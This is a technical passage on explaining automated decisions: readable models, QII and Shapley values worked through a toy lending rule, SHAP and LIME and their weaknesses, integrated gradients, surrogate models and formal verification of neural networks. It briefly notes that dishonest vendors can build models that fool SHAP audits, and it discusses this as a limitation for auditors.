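Because of these difficulties, Rudin argues against using black boxes for high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model would do. An explanation built afterwards cannot match the black box in every case, she argues, because if it did, the lender could throw away the black box and use the explanation. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and the operator may not know which cases those are. Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. One of her examples is the short rule list that is about as accurate as COMPAS. The Rashomon effect is a more general reason to doubt the trade-off, since there is a fair chance that one of the many equally accurate models is simple.

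This argument is strong against an unreadable credit score but much weaker against a system that has to read letters, medical notes or computer code. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, agrees with Rudin about explanations after the fact but replies that "one cannot replace an LLM [large language model] with a decision tree". Leonelli proposes that the language model extract facts from a document and pass them to a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and probabilities that experts draw up in advance. For a benefit claim, the variables might include employment, income, residency and contributions, and a claimant could then challenge a particular step. However, the language model could still misread the claimant's letter, and Leonelli concedes that translating text into variables is an unsolved part of the design.

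*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* challenges the assumption that a language model has to be unreadable in the first place. Its researchers, at the company Guide Labs, drew up a list of more than 33,000 concepts and labelled over a trillion tokens of text with them. They then trained Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model with an extra layer just before the output, in which the model has to express its internal state in terms of these concepts plus a remainder. The score of each candidate token is a plain sum:

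score of a token = contributions of the named concepts + contribution of the remainder

Suppose a model of this kind processes a loan application and gives the word "refuse" a score of 4.0, the sum of 2.5 from "low income", 0.9 from "short credit record" and 0.6 from everything else. The word "approve" scores 1.8. Removing the "low income" contribution to "refuse" would lower its score to exactly 1.5, so the model would choose "approve". This calculation needs no separate approximation, unlike the Dallas graph, because the model itself uses this sum to choose the word.

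The model scores within about 10% of the average benchmark result of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. That gap reflects both the readable design and having less computing power for training. Training models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power, better isolates the layer's effect. The layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Extending this result to the much larger models that now lead the field is an extrapolation, but if it holds, lost performance would be a much weaker excuse for opacity.

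The guarantee covers only the last step. The sum shows exactly how much "low income" contributed to the word "refuse", but an ordinary neural network with billions of parameters identified low income in the application. The label may also fit badly, and part of the score may come from the unnamed remainder. To find out which words in the application led to "low income", the operator would still have to remove some of them and see whether the contribution changed. Steerling-8B's training on texts with hidden words helps here, because it prepared the model to handle missing input.

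## Measuring the influence of inputs by changing them

The simplest way to find out whether an input matters is to change it and see what happens to the output. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, turned this idea into a family of measures called QII. They intended the results for reports that would accompany automated decisions and state how much each input mattered.

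QII needs more access than most outsiders have. The analyst must be able to submit any combination of inputs, see every output and have a large set of typical cases. Even a regulator would need the lender's cooperation to get this access.

### Replacing an input with a random draw

The analyst starts by choosing a quantity of interest, the number that the report is supposed to explain. This could be the decision about one applicant, the share of women a company hires, or the gap between its hiring rates for women and men. The analyst then replaces one input with a random value from the population, leaves the other inputs alone, and measures the quantity again:

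influence of an input = quantity with the real inputs − quantity with that input replaced

For a single decision, the analyst can instead report the chance that the random value changes the decision, which avoids minus signs.

Datta and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented moving company that uses software to choose its staff. The inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, and men tend to lift more than women. The software approves 20% of the women. When an analyst replaces every woman's gender with a random one, the number of approved women does not change. When the analyst replaces their lifting ability instead, women's hiring goes up by 20%. The software therefore uses lifting ability and ignores gender, even though its decisions correlate with gender. The correlation alone can't show which input the software uses, because gender and lifting ability are themselves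 correlated. Which one it uses could decide a lawsuit, since a US company may be able to defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

The same thing happened with real data. Datta and colleagues trained models on US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, once with gender among the inputs and once without it. They used several training methods, including logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. Removing gender from the logistic model barely changed the correlation between gender and the model's output, from 0.218 to 0.215, but gender's influence fell from 0.036 to 0. The influence had to fall to 0 because QII cannot give influence to an input that the model never receives. An auditor who relied on the correlation could not have told which model had gender as an input.

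The second model still gave men and women different results, because other inputs stood in for gender. An analyst can use QII to look for these stand-ins by choosing the gap between the sexes as the quantity of interest. In one of the income models, marital status had more influence on that gap than sex did. An operator checking for indirect discrimination needs this measurement too, since zero influence for gender shows only that the model doesn't use the gender field.

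Datta and colleagues also tested the method on known amounts of discrimination. They assigned people to random ZIP codes and, in some ZIP codes, rejected everyone from a protected group. As the share of discriminatory ZIP codes rose, the measured influence of gender on the income predictions rose almost in proportion.

### When no single input changes the decision

No single change would get the loan applicant with three noes approved, so each of her inputs has an influence of 0. Datta and colleagues measured the influence of every input for 19,537 people in the census data, and for more than half of them, also, no single input influenced the prediction. It would be absurd to conclude that nothing about these people mattered to the prediction.

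QII therefore also measures the influence of sets. The analyst replaces several inputs at once, taking the new values together from one randomly chosen person, so that they form a combination that really occurs. For the refused applicant, the results are:

| Inputs replaced | Chance that the decision changes |
|---|---|
| any one input | 0 |
| income and record | 1/4 |
| income and home | 1/4 |
| record and home | 0 |
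| all three | 3/8 |

Replacing income and record changes the decision only if both new answers are "yes", which happens a quarter of the time. Replacing record and home can't change it because her income is still low.

The marginal influence of an input is how much replacing it adds to the influence of the inputs already replaced. Income adds nothing when replaced first, 1/4 after the record, and 3/8 after both other inputs. An influence report needs one number per input, so Datta and colleagues average these additions over every order of replacement. This average is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide joint earnings among cooperating players.

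| Order of replacement | Income adds | Record adds | Home adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, record, home | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| income, home, record | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| record, income, home | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
| record, home, income | 3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| home, income, record | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| home, record, income | 3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **5/24** | **2/24** | **2/24** |

Unlike the one-at-a-time test, the Shapley values distinguish the real rule from its two alternatives. They would all be 0 if the lender refused everybody and all 4/24 if it approved anyone with two of the three advantages. The real rule's values, 5/24, 2/24 and 2/24, rank the inputs but don't show how they combine, so nobody could tell from them that the applicant needs a higher income and one other advantage.

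If the analyst randomly replaces one input at a time and averages the results over all eight kinds of applicant, replacing income changes the decision 3/8 of the time, while replacing either record or home changes it 1/8 of the time. Income can make a difference only to the six kinds of applicant who have a record or a home, and half the time the random draw returns the answer they already had. These averages describe how the lender treats applicants in general. For the applicant with three noes, the figure for income is 0, so an operator would be wrong to apply the average of 3/8 to her.

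### Why the Shapley value

Marginal influences can be averaged in many ways. The case for Shapley's method rests on axioms, which are properties a fair measure ought to have. Two inputs that always add the same amount should get the same score (symmetry). An input that never adds anything should get zero (dummy). The scores should add up to the influence of all the inputs together (efficiency), as 5/24, 2/24 and 2/24 add up to 3/8.

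Shapley proved that his value is the only one that satisfies these axioms and one more, additivity. Additivity requires an input's score for the sum of two quantities of interest to equal the sum of its scores for each. Datta and colleagues see little intuitive reason to require this of a measure of influence. They rely instead on H. Peyton Young's 1985 proof that the Shapley value is the only one that satisfies symmetry, efficiency and monotonicity. Monotonicity requires that if an input such as gender adds at least as much influence in one loan application as in another, whatever else changes, its score must be at least as high in the first application.

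They had good reason to be wary of additivity. A year earlier, in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, Datta, Datta and colleagues had proved that additivity, the dummy axiom and a stricter form of symmetry together force every input's influence to be zero. The stricter symmetry also requires that relabelling an input's values, such as swapping "yes" and "no", leave the scores unchanged. The earlier paper dropped additivity and arrived at a much simpler measure, which counts how often changing one input changes the decision. For the lender's eight combinations, the counts are 6, 2 and 2, in the same proportions as the population averages above.

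The axioms determine how to divide influence among the inputs, given how much influence each *set* of inputs has. Most of the later disputes are about how to measure the influence of a set, which the axioms do not determine.

### Reports about real people

Datta and colleagues produced Shapley reports for a few individuals whose incomes a decision forest had predicted. A decision forest is a model that combines the answers of many decision trees. One of the individuals, "Mr X", was a 23-year-old from Vietnam with capital gains of $14,344. The model predicted a low income for him, although only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 have a low income. According to the report, the strongest influences towards this prediction were his marital status, his relationship to others in his household and his education, rather than the ethnicity or country of origin he might have suspected.

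Mr X could conclude that his ethnicity was not among the main influences. But his score for marital status is an average over many situations in which other inputs also changed, so he could not conclude that the model would have predicted a high income if he had been married.

"Mr Z" was a respondent in a survey of young Americans. A model predicted that he had a history of arrests, although he had no history of drug use or smoking. His report showed that his race, birth year and gender had influenced the prediction most. This was enough to show that the model actively used race, and most operators would consider that a reason to stop using the model, whatever the exact influence score.

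Exact Shapley values take too long to calculate for most models. The income data have 13 inputs, which one could replace in more than six billion orders. Datta and colleagues estimate the averages from random samples instead. To have 95% confidence that an estimated average is within ε of the true one, an analyst needs about

ln 40 / (2ε<sup>2</sup>)

samples, however large the population is. For an error of 0.01 this comes to about 18,400. Datta and colleagues used 37,000, which took 7 to 9 seconds per personal report for most types of model. One slow type took 42 minutes.

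An error of 0.01 is small next to the applicant's 5/24, but it is nearly as large as some influences that matter in practice, such as the 0.012 that Datta and colleagues found for gender in their income forest. An operator checking for a small influence from a forbidden factor may therefore need many more samples than one who wants the main reasons for a refusal. The formula describes the worst case, though, and the actual error will often be smaller.

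A published report might also reveal something about the people whose records supply the random values. Datta and colleagues show that when the groups are large, a little added noise protects these people while barely changing the results. But for a group of 271 people, the noise needed to protect a measurement of group disparity made the result useless 13% of the time.

The method also assumes that each input means something to the reader. Datta and colleagues left images and speech to future work, because learning that one pixel had an influence of 0.002 would not help the reader. Single words in a long text raise a similar problem.

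### What should replace a missing input

Most people who use Shapley values to explain a model use SHAP, a tool that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. A SHAP report starts from the model's average output and adds one score for each input until it reaches the output for the case in question. The lender approves 3/8 of all applicants, so the report on the refused applicant would be:

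3/8 − 5/24 − 2/24 − 2/24 = 0

These are the same as the QII scores except for the minus signs. QII replaces her answers one by one, while SHAP starts with none of them and fills them in one by one. The averages over all orders are the same if both methods draw the missing answers in the same way.

The analyst can draw the missing answers from anyone in the population (independent draws) or only from people who share the answers already filled in (conditional draws). The choice makes no difference in the loan example, because its inputs are unrelated, but it makes a large difference when inputs are related, as they usually are.

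Suppose the lender switches to a simpler rule and approves everyone with a high income and a long record. It no longer considers home ownership. Suppose also that everyone with a long record owns a home and nobody else does. The lender again refuses the applicant with three noes, and the sizes of her scores are:

| | Income | Record | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 3/24 | 3/24 | 0 |
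| Conditional draws | 2/24 | 2/24 | 2/24 |

Under the new rule the lender approves a quarter of all applicants. With conditional draws, fixing any one of her answers lowers that chance to 0. This includes her lack of a home, because everyone without a home has a short record. Each of the three inputs comes first in a third of the orders, and whichever comes first is credited with the whole drop, so each gets a third of 1/4, or 1/12. The home gets as much credit as the income, although the lender never considers whether an applicant has a home.

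*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that this is a mistake. It distinguishes a person's real characteristics from the values entered into the program. A person's home and credit record may have common causes, but the program's output depends only on the entries, and changing one entry does not change the others. To measure the effect of an entry, the analyst should therefore use independent draws. SHAP's original theory was based on conditional draws, but the software used independent ones as an approximation because they are much easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues concluded that independent draws were correct and that the theory was wrong, and they warned other researchers against "improving" SHAP with better conditional estimates.

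Independent draws have their own serious drawback because they create unrealistic cases. In the example, the analyst would submit applicants with a long record and no home, though no such applicants exist. A simple rule handles these cases without trouble, but a trained model's answers may not be sensible because its training data included no such people. The census data that Datta and colleagues used contain an extreme example. They record education twice, as a level and as a number, so Mr X has "11th" and 7. Replacing only the number produces people whose two education entries contradict each other.

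Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that a dishonest developer can exploit the unrealistic cases SHAP submits to a model. They cite researchers who built models that discriminated illegally against realistic applicants but behaved differently on SHAP's unrealistic cases, so the explanations looked fair. This poses little risk to an operator who built the model in-house, but a fair-looking explanation doesn't prove that a purchased model is fair, because the vendor may have something to hide.

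Kumar and colleagues do not recommend conditional draws either. Exact conditional scores for *d* inputs require estimating up to 2<sup>*d*</sup> different probability distributions from limited data. The scores also depend on which inputs the analyst lists. In the example with the simpler rule, leaving home ownership out of the report would raise income from 2/24 to 3/24, level with the credit record. With home ownership included, it and the credit record together count for twice as much as income. Two auditors could therefore disagree about how important income is, even though the lender's rule and its applicants are the same in both reports.

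Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including SHAP's creators Lundberg and Lee, replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that neither method is right in general. They argued that independent draws suit people who want to understand a particular model, while conditional draws suit people who want to learn about the world from the data.

Their first experiment used a model of default risk they had trained on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's inputs by score and reset up to ten of them, in that order, to the average value. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking from independent draws. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a model that adds up weighted inputs, the independent-draw score of an input is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much resetting it changes the prediction. Still,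 the experiment illustrates how an applicant who follows the other ranking could spend a year improving something the model does not use.

The second experiment simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, using real gene measurements from leukaemia patients. Conditional draws recovered more of the 40 genes than independent draws did. Genes often vary together, and the model had kept only some from each group, so it helped that conditional draws spread the credit over the whole group. Chen and colleagues got similar results with independent draws by training a different kind of model that spreads its weights over related genes. Training it took seconds, whereas the preparation for the conditional scores had taken six hours.

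An operator's questions about a wrong entry or a forbidden factor are mostly about the model, so independent draws are the better default. Conditional draws can still help find inputs that stand in for a forbidden factor. Chen and colleagues trained a model of mortality on health data from 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. Conditional draws still gave body mass index a nonzero score, because it correlates with inputs such as waist circumference. If the missing input had been race, this score would have been a useful warning, although Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a simple check of correlations could give the same one.

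Instead of using random draws, the analyst can compare the applicant with one particular person, which the general scheme of Datta and colleagues allows. Under the lender's original rule, suppose the refused applicant asks why her neighbour, who has a high income and a long record but no home, got a loan. Replacing her answers with his gives income and record a score of 1/2 each and home a score of 0, whereas the comparison with the whole population gave home a score of 2/24. Both sets of scores are correct, but the comparison with the neighbour answers a question that somebody might actually ask. Kumar and colleagues note that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and that the average output may be an outcome nobody could receive, as is the case with the lender's average of 37.5% approval.

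### What the average can hide

Kumar and colleagues also object to Shapley values in cases where the inputs are independent and the choice of draws makes no difference. Suppose a model computes a person's score as 2 − (*x* − 1)<sup>2</sup> from a single input *x*, and the average score is 0. A person with *x* = 1 has a score of 2, so *x* gets a Shapley value of +2. She already has the highest possible score, and any change to *x* would lower it, but she might take the positive value to mean that a higher *x* would help her further. The Shapley value correctly measures how far her *x* put her above the average, but it doesn't show how changing *x* would affect her score.

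Kumar and colleagues also consider a model that multiplies independent inputs whose averages are all zero. Each input gets an equal share of the output. If the inputs are 1 and 100, the output is 100 and each input gets 50. They find this uninformative because one input is so much larger than the other. But replacing either input with its average would reduce the output to 0, so equal shares are defensible. The example mainly shows that "importance" has no single meaning when inputs interact.

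Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva, who work on explanations that can be proved logically, made a more radical criticism in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They call an input relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values fix the decision whatever the other inputs are. One of their examples is the original loan rule in abstract form. Under this rule, a low income is enough for a refusal, so income is the only relevant input for a low-income applicant who has a short record and owns a home. Her Shapley values, measured as effects on approval, are −0.417 for income, −0.042 for the record and +0.083 for the home, so both irrelevant inputs have nonzero scores.

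Whether this is an error depends on what the score is for. Owning a home does help applicants with high incomes, and the average includes cases in which the analyst has replaced her low income with a high one. The dummy axiom requires a zero only for inputs that never add anything, so the score does not violate it. An operator can use the +0.083 to learn how the lender treats home ownership. But checking whether a typing error in the home entry led to the refusal would waste the operator's time, because correcting it could not have changed the decision.

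In other examples, the scores are harder to defend. Huang and Marques-Silva describe a rule with four yes/no inputs that approves a case when exactly two of the first three are "yes" and the fourth is also "yes". The rule refuses a case with four yeses. The fourth input gets the largest score, 0.17, against −0.12 for each of the others. But the rule refuses this case because the first three inputs are all "yes", so changing the fourth would not change the decision.

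*Explainability is Not a Game*, a later article on the same objection, describes a model that predicts how many extracurricular activities a college's students take up. The model predicts one activity for every honours student. For other students, it predicts four or seven if they study arts, depending on whether they come from a rural or an urban home, and none if they study anything else. For an honours student in the sciences from an urban home, only her honours status matters to the prediction of 1, yet its Shapley value is 0, while her field of study gets −0.5. Learning that she is an honours student lowers the expected number of activities if nothing else is known about her, but raises it if she is already known to study science. These effects cancel out when averaged over all the orders in which her attributes could be learned.

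The scores in this last example depend on the quantity of interest. They measure influence on the average number of activities, which is raised by the arts students' fours and sevens. If the analyst instead measures how likely the prediction is to change, as QII allows, honours status scores 1/2 and the other inputs score 0, which is the sensible answer. This does not fix the low-income homeowner's scores, because they already concern a yes/no decision, and measuring the chance of a change only reverses their signs.

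It is also unclear how often such cases arise in practice. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that for any number of inputs from four upwards, some rules give an irrelevant input the highest score, but this does not show that such rules are common among trained models. For four yes/no inputs, their lower bound, which they call loose, guarantees only one rule among the 65,536 possible in which an irrelevant input outscores a relevant one. However, the loan rule is a very ordinary lending rule, and irrelevant inputs already get credit for its decisions.

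The SHAP tool adds an error of its own because it only approximates Shapley values. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) originally aimed to check the tool on models simple enough for exact calculation. They found that its ranking of the inputs almost never matched the exact ranking.

In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), the critics Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva now object to how SHAP scores a set of inputs, by the average output when those inputs are known, and no longer to Shapley values as such. In their corrected version, a set scores 1 if it guarantees the decision and 0 if it does not, and Shapley's formula then divides the credit as before. For the low-income homeowner, income gets 1 and the other inputs get 0. For the applicant with three noes, income gets 2/3 and the other two get 1/6 each, because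 a low income guarantees a refusal and so does having neither a record nor a home. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) outlines a simple modification of the SHAP tool that corrects some of the known faults.

The corrected scores would help an operator who is checking entries, because an input that could not have mattered always gets zero. They are less suited to describing tendencies, because a set of inputs that settles the decision in 99% of cases is given no more weight than a set that never settles it. They are also harder to compute. Standard Shapley values can be computed exactly and quickly for some simple types of model, but Huang and Marques-Silva argue that no fast method can always give irrelevant inputs a zero for these models unless P = NP, which most computer scientists do not believe.

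## Fitting a simple model to the black box

An analyst can fit a simple model, called a surrogate, to a black box's outputs and read that model instead of scoring the black box's inputs directly. A surrogate may imitate the black box near one case or across all cases. An operator can follow a surrogate as easily as a points score, but what the operator can learn from it about the black box depends on its fidelity, which is how closely its outputs match the black box's.

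### LIME step by step

The best-known local surrogate is LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). In one of their examples, a classifier had to tell whether a message came from a discussion group about atheism or one about Christianity. To explain its answer for one message, an analyst using LIME would:

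1. create thousands of variants of the message by deleting random words;
2. ask the classifier how probable "atheism" is for each variant;
3. give each variant a weight, which is smaller the less it resembles the original message;
4. fit a linear model that assigns numbers to a few words and adds up the numbers of the words present, so that its totals match the classifier's answers as closely as possible, especially for variants with large weights.

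In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimizes

Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))<sup>2</sup> + Ω(*g*)

Here *f*(*z*) is the black box's answer for a variant *z*, *g*(*z*) is the surrogate's answer, and π(*z*) is the variant's weight. The weight is exp(−*D*<sup>2</sup>/σ<sup>2</sup>), where *D* is the distance between the variant and the original. The kernel width σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. If σ is small, only variants very close to the original affect the fit. The last term, Ω(*g*), penalizes complexity. For text, it rules out any model that uses more words than the analyst allows.

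The classifier correctly classified 94% of the messages held back for testing. But LIME's explanation for one message gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either belief. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were from the atheism group. An operator who saw this explanation would have good reason not to use the classifier on messages from other sources.

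LIME only needs to submit cases and see the answers, so it also works on a model whose inner workings are secret. In 2016, explaining one prediction on a laptop took under three seconds for a forest of 1,000 trees and about ten minutes for a large image network. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words, and working with patches limits what it can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photos "retro". The sepia tone covers the whole picture, so a list of important patches cannot explain the label.

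### How near is near?

In the loan example, the variants are the other seven combinations of answers. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, and all eight combinations have equal weight, the best linear fit is

approval = −0.25 + 0.75 × high income + 0.25 × long record + 0.25 × homeowner

Each coefficient is the difference between two approval rates. The lender approves three quarters of applicants with a high income and nobody else, which gives 0.75. It approves half of those with a long record and a quarter of those without one, which gives 0.25, and the figures for homeowners are the same. The fit explains 11/15 of the variance in the decisions, or 73%. It predicts −0.25 for the applicant with none of these three attributes, which cannot be a probability, but if the operator treats any value above 0.5 as an approval, the fit reproduces all eight decisions.

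For a more local explanation, the analyst could use only this applicant and the three cases that are one change away. The lender refuses all four, so the best fit has a coefficient of 0 for every input, and it matches those four decisions perfectly. The operator would learn from one report that income matters three times as much as a home, and from the other that nothing matters. Both reports describe the same lender correctly, but over different neighbourhoods. LIME's weights usually produce something in between:

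| Weight of cases with one, two and three changes | Income | Record | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.80, 0.64, 0.51 (LIME's default) | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), a mathematical analysis of the version for tables, gives the formula for the default weights. The default kernel width grows with the number of inputs, so a case that differs from the applicant's in every respect always gets 51% of the weight of her own case, whether there are three inputs or 300. A default report is therefore closer to an average over all the variants than to a description of the applicant's immediate surroundings, which is how an operator might understand "local".

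Garreau and von Luxburg also proved that LIME gives an unused input a coefficient of 0, apart from random error. A clearly nonzero coefficient for a forbidden factor is therefore good evidence that the model uses it. A coefficient of 0 is much weaker evidence that the model ignores the factor, because an input's effects can cancel out at certain kernel widths. By default, LIME divides each numerical input into four ranges, and the explanation depends only on which ranges the applicant's values fall into. Two applicants whose incomes differ by one euro can get completely different explanations if a boundary lies between them.

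Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, used three kernel widths to explain one prediction of a wine classifier and got three very different reports. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero. The classifier may have been flat around that wine, as the lender's rule is around the refused applicant. The zeros may instead have come from LIME's slight penalty on large coefficients, which can outweigh the data and push the coefficients towards zero when nearly all the weights are tiny.

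Widening the neighbourhood makes LIME's results steadier but worsens the local fit, according to *OptiLIME* (2020). *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) notes that no criterion for choosing the width is widely accepted. An operator can instead ask for reports at several widths. If the refused applicant's coefficients were zero in the narrowest neighbourhood and positive in wider ones, the reports together would suggest that she needs more than one change, which no single report would show.

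### Whether repeated fits agree

LIME draws its variants at random, so two runs on the same case give slightly different reports. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured the difference for a decision forest that predicts incomes from census data, explaining the predictions for 120 people five times each with 5,000 variants per run. The rankings of the 12 inputs from two LIME runs had a median correlation of 0.944, where 1 means identical rankings. The figure for SHAP was 0.997, though the two tools had different computing budgets. With either tool, the top three inputs were usually the same in both runs.

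The linear models often fitted poorly, which makes this result less reassuring. The median fit explained only 54.5% of the variance in the forest's answers around the case, and a fifth of the fits explained less than half. LIME can therefore produce nearly the same ranking every time even when its linear model imitates the black box poorly.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) studied how far down a ranking the order can be trusted in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*. They ran each tool 50 times on each of 50 cases from four datasets, then counted down from the top input until two inputs' scores overlapped too much across runs to separate them. For decision forests, SHAP's count was at least as high as LIME's in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset.

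LIME may be less stable on long inputs. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) tested it on models that make predictions from sequences of events. Its stability fell as the sequences got longer, clearly for neural networks (a correlation of −0.66) but only slightly for a tree-based model (−0.16). For images, *Inpainting Insights* (2026) compared rankings of an image's ten most important regions across ten runs and reports an average agreement of 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1.

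Generating more variants reduces this kind of noise because the coefficients settle on fixed values as the number grows. It does not help with choosing which variants to generate, and that choice can matter much more. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) explained predictions for 250 people in the census data by fitting surrogates to several kinds of variants. It started with a sample of real people similar to the person whose prediction was being explained. Drawing a second sample from the same pool changed the top-ranked input for 8% of the 250 people. Shuffling answers among the similar people changed it for 16% to 20%, although the resulting surrogates matched the model about equally well.

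When Burger let LIME generate its own variants, the top input changed for 90% of people. These surrogates also matched the model less well, with an average squared error of 0.017 instead of 0.006. LIME's variants differ from real neighbours in several respects, so Burger does not attribute these results to any one difference. An operator who reruns LIME with the same settings and gets the same top input has ruled out only chance variation in the sampling.

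### Gradients and integrated gradients

When the neighbourhood around a case is made as small as possible, the linear fit becomes the gradient, which is the slope of the model's output at that case. Calculating the gradient normally requires access to the model's internals, or an owner who supplies gradients on request. The output must also change smoothly. A decision forest's output jumps between fixed values, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't explain its decisions.

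Even in a smooth model, a gradient misses any input whose effect has levelled off. Suppose a credit score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as income goes from zero to €50,000, then stays at 1. For someone who earns €100,000 the gradient is 0, although her income is the only reason for her perfect score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to solve this problem. The analyst chooses a baseline, such as an income of zero or an all-black image, and moves in a straight line from there to the actual case:

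integrated gradient = (actual value − baseline value) × average slope along the line

The slope is 1/50,000 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so it averages 1/100,000. Multiplying this average by €100,000 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in output. With several inputs, the scores always add up to the difference between the output for the case and the output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues needed between 20 and 300 gradient calculations for each explanation.

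Yes/no answers have no slope unless the model also accepts values in between, such as half a home. Neural networks do accept them, and this has an odd consequence. Here are two smooth models that both make the lender's eight decisions:

- Model A multiplies: income × (record + home − record × home).
- Model B gives two points for income and one each for record and home, then subtracts 2. It replaces results below 0 with 0 and results above 1 with 1.

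For the applicant with three noes, every gradient is 0 in both models. If the baseline is an applicant with three yeses, her integrated gradients have these sizes:

| | Income | Record | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Model B | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In model B, the points fall from 4 to 0 as all three answers move together from "yes" to "no". The output falls only while the points go from 3 to 2, and income accounts for half of that drop. Model A's output falls along a different curve. The two models would treat any given real applicant the same way, and their scores differ only because the calculation includes imaginary applicants who have, for example, a fraction of a home.

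Sundararajan and colleagues defend their method with axioms, one of which requires identical scores for networks that compute the same function. Models A and B do not violate this axiom, because they differ on the in-between values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the method still depends on assumptions, because the proofs fix the straight line and the class of methods considered in advance.

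### Imitating the whole model

A surrogate can also approximate the black box across all cases. To extract a decision tree, an analyst queries the black box about many cases and finds the question that best separates approvals from refusals. The analyst then splits the cases by their answers and repeats the search within each group until the tree is as large as a reader can follow. For the lender, the first question would be about income, and later ones about the record and the home. A tree with all three questions reproduces the rule exactly, while a tree with only the first approves everyone with a high income.

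The usual measure of a tree's fidelity is how often it agrees with the black box on new cases. The one-question tree agrees on seven of the eight combinations, or 87.5%. This figure changes with the mix of applicants. If only 2% of the lender's real applicants had a high income but neither a record nor a home, fidelity would be 98%, yet the tree would be wrong about every person in that group. Burger writes the general relation as a weighted average:

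overall error = sum over all groups of (group's share of cases × error within the group)

A small group can therefore have a very high error without much effect on the total. This happens even in local surrogates. Burger fitted them around 50 cases that were hard for a small neural network to classify. The average squared error was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the case. Only 4.3% of the test cases were that close, so their higher error had little effect on the average. An operator who has to decide about one person should ask for the error near that person's case. A single query is enough to check whether the surrogate agrees with the black box on that case.

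### Coarse copies that come with a guarantee

When one bad output could injure somebody, engineers need more than average agreement. They can try to prove a limit that holds for every permitted input. Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, did this for a network that predicts the position of a robot arm's tip along one axis from the angles of its six joints. All the training positions were between −0.35 and 0.35 metres, and the researchers wanted to be sure that the network would never predict a position outside this range.

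They built an abstraction, a coarse copy of the network in which each internal unit produces a range of values instead of a single number. The range always contains the real unit's output. If the copy's final range stays within the limits for all permitted joint angles, the real network's output must as well. Testing on samples cannot establish this. But the guarantee covers only the limits, so a prediction inside them can still be wrong, and the proof does not show why the network made it.

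If the copy's range crosses a limit, either the network is unsafe or the copy is too coarse. Suppose the limit is 0.35, and a network adds up the outputs of three units to a total that never exceeds 0.3. If each unit's range can overshoot by 0.125, the copy may reach 0.675 and cause a false alarm. Pulina and Tacchella's software therefore runs the real network on the input that raised the alarm. If the real output is acceptable, the software narrows the ranges and tries again. With ranges a tenth as wide, the copy could reach at most 0.3375, which is within the limit.

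The robot network had three units in its internal layer. Its typical error was 2.4 centimetres, which would normally count as very good. Yet the software found joint angles for which the network predicted positions beyond ±0.55 metres, and the tightest limit it could prove was ±0.575. In one check, making the ranges ten times narrower for greater precision raised the solving time from 0.13 to 30 seconds, and another factor of ten raised it to 27 hours. Pulina and Tacchella then added two of the inputs that had caused false alarms to the training data, with the correct positions, which let them prove a limit of ±0.355.

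Researchers now compare much faster tools in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists test networks that range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. A network is listed because somebody considered it worth attempting, even if no tool succeeded. The largest network is an image classifier, and some of its tasks involve changing only one pixel. The competition also includes two vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with language models. Their designers kept them small, at around 70,000 parameters, because transformers are so difficult to verify.

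One of the competition's tasks applies this strict standard to a surrogate. A set of linear models imitates a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, and the tools must prove that the network's output never differs from the linear models' output by more than a fixed margin. A surrogate that passed would have a known worst-case error, so its error could not be larger than that for any rare group.

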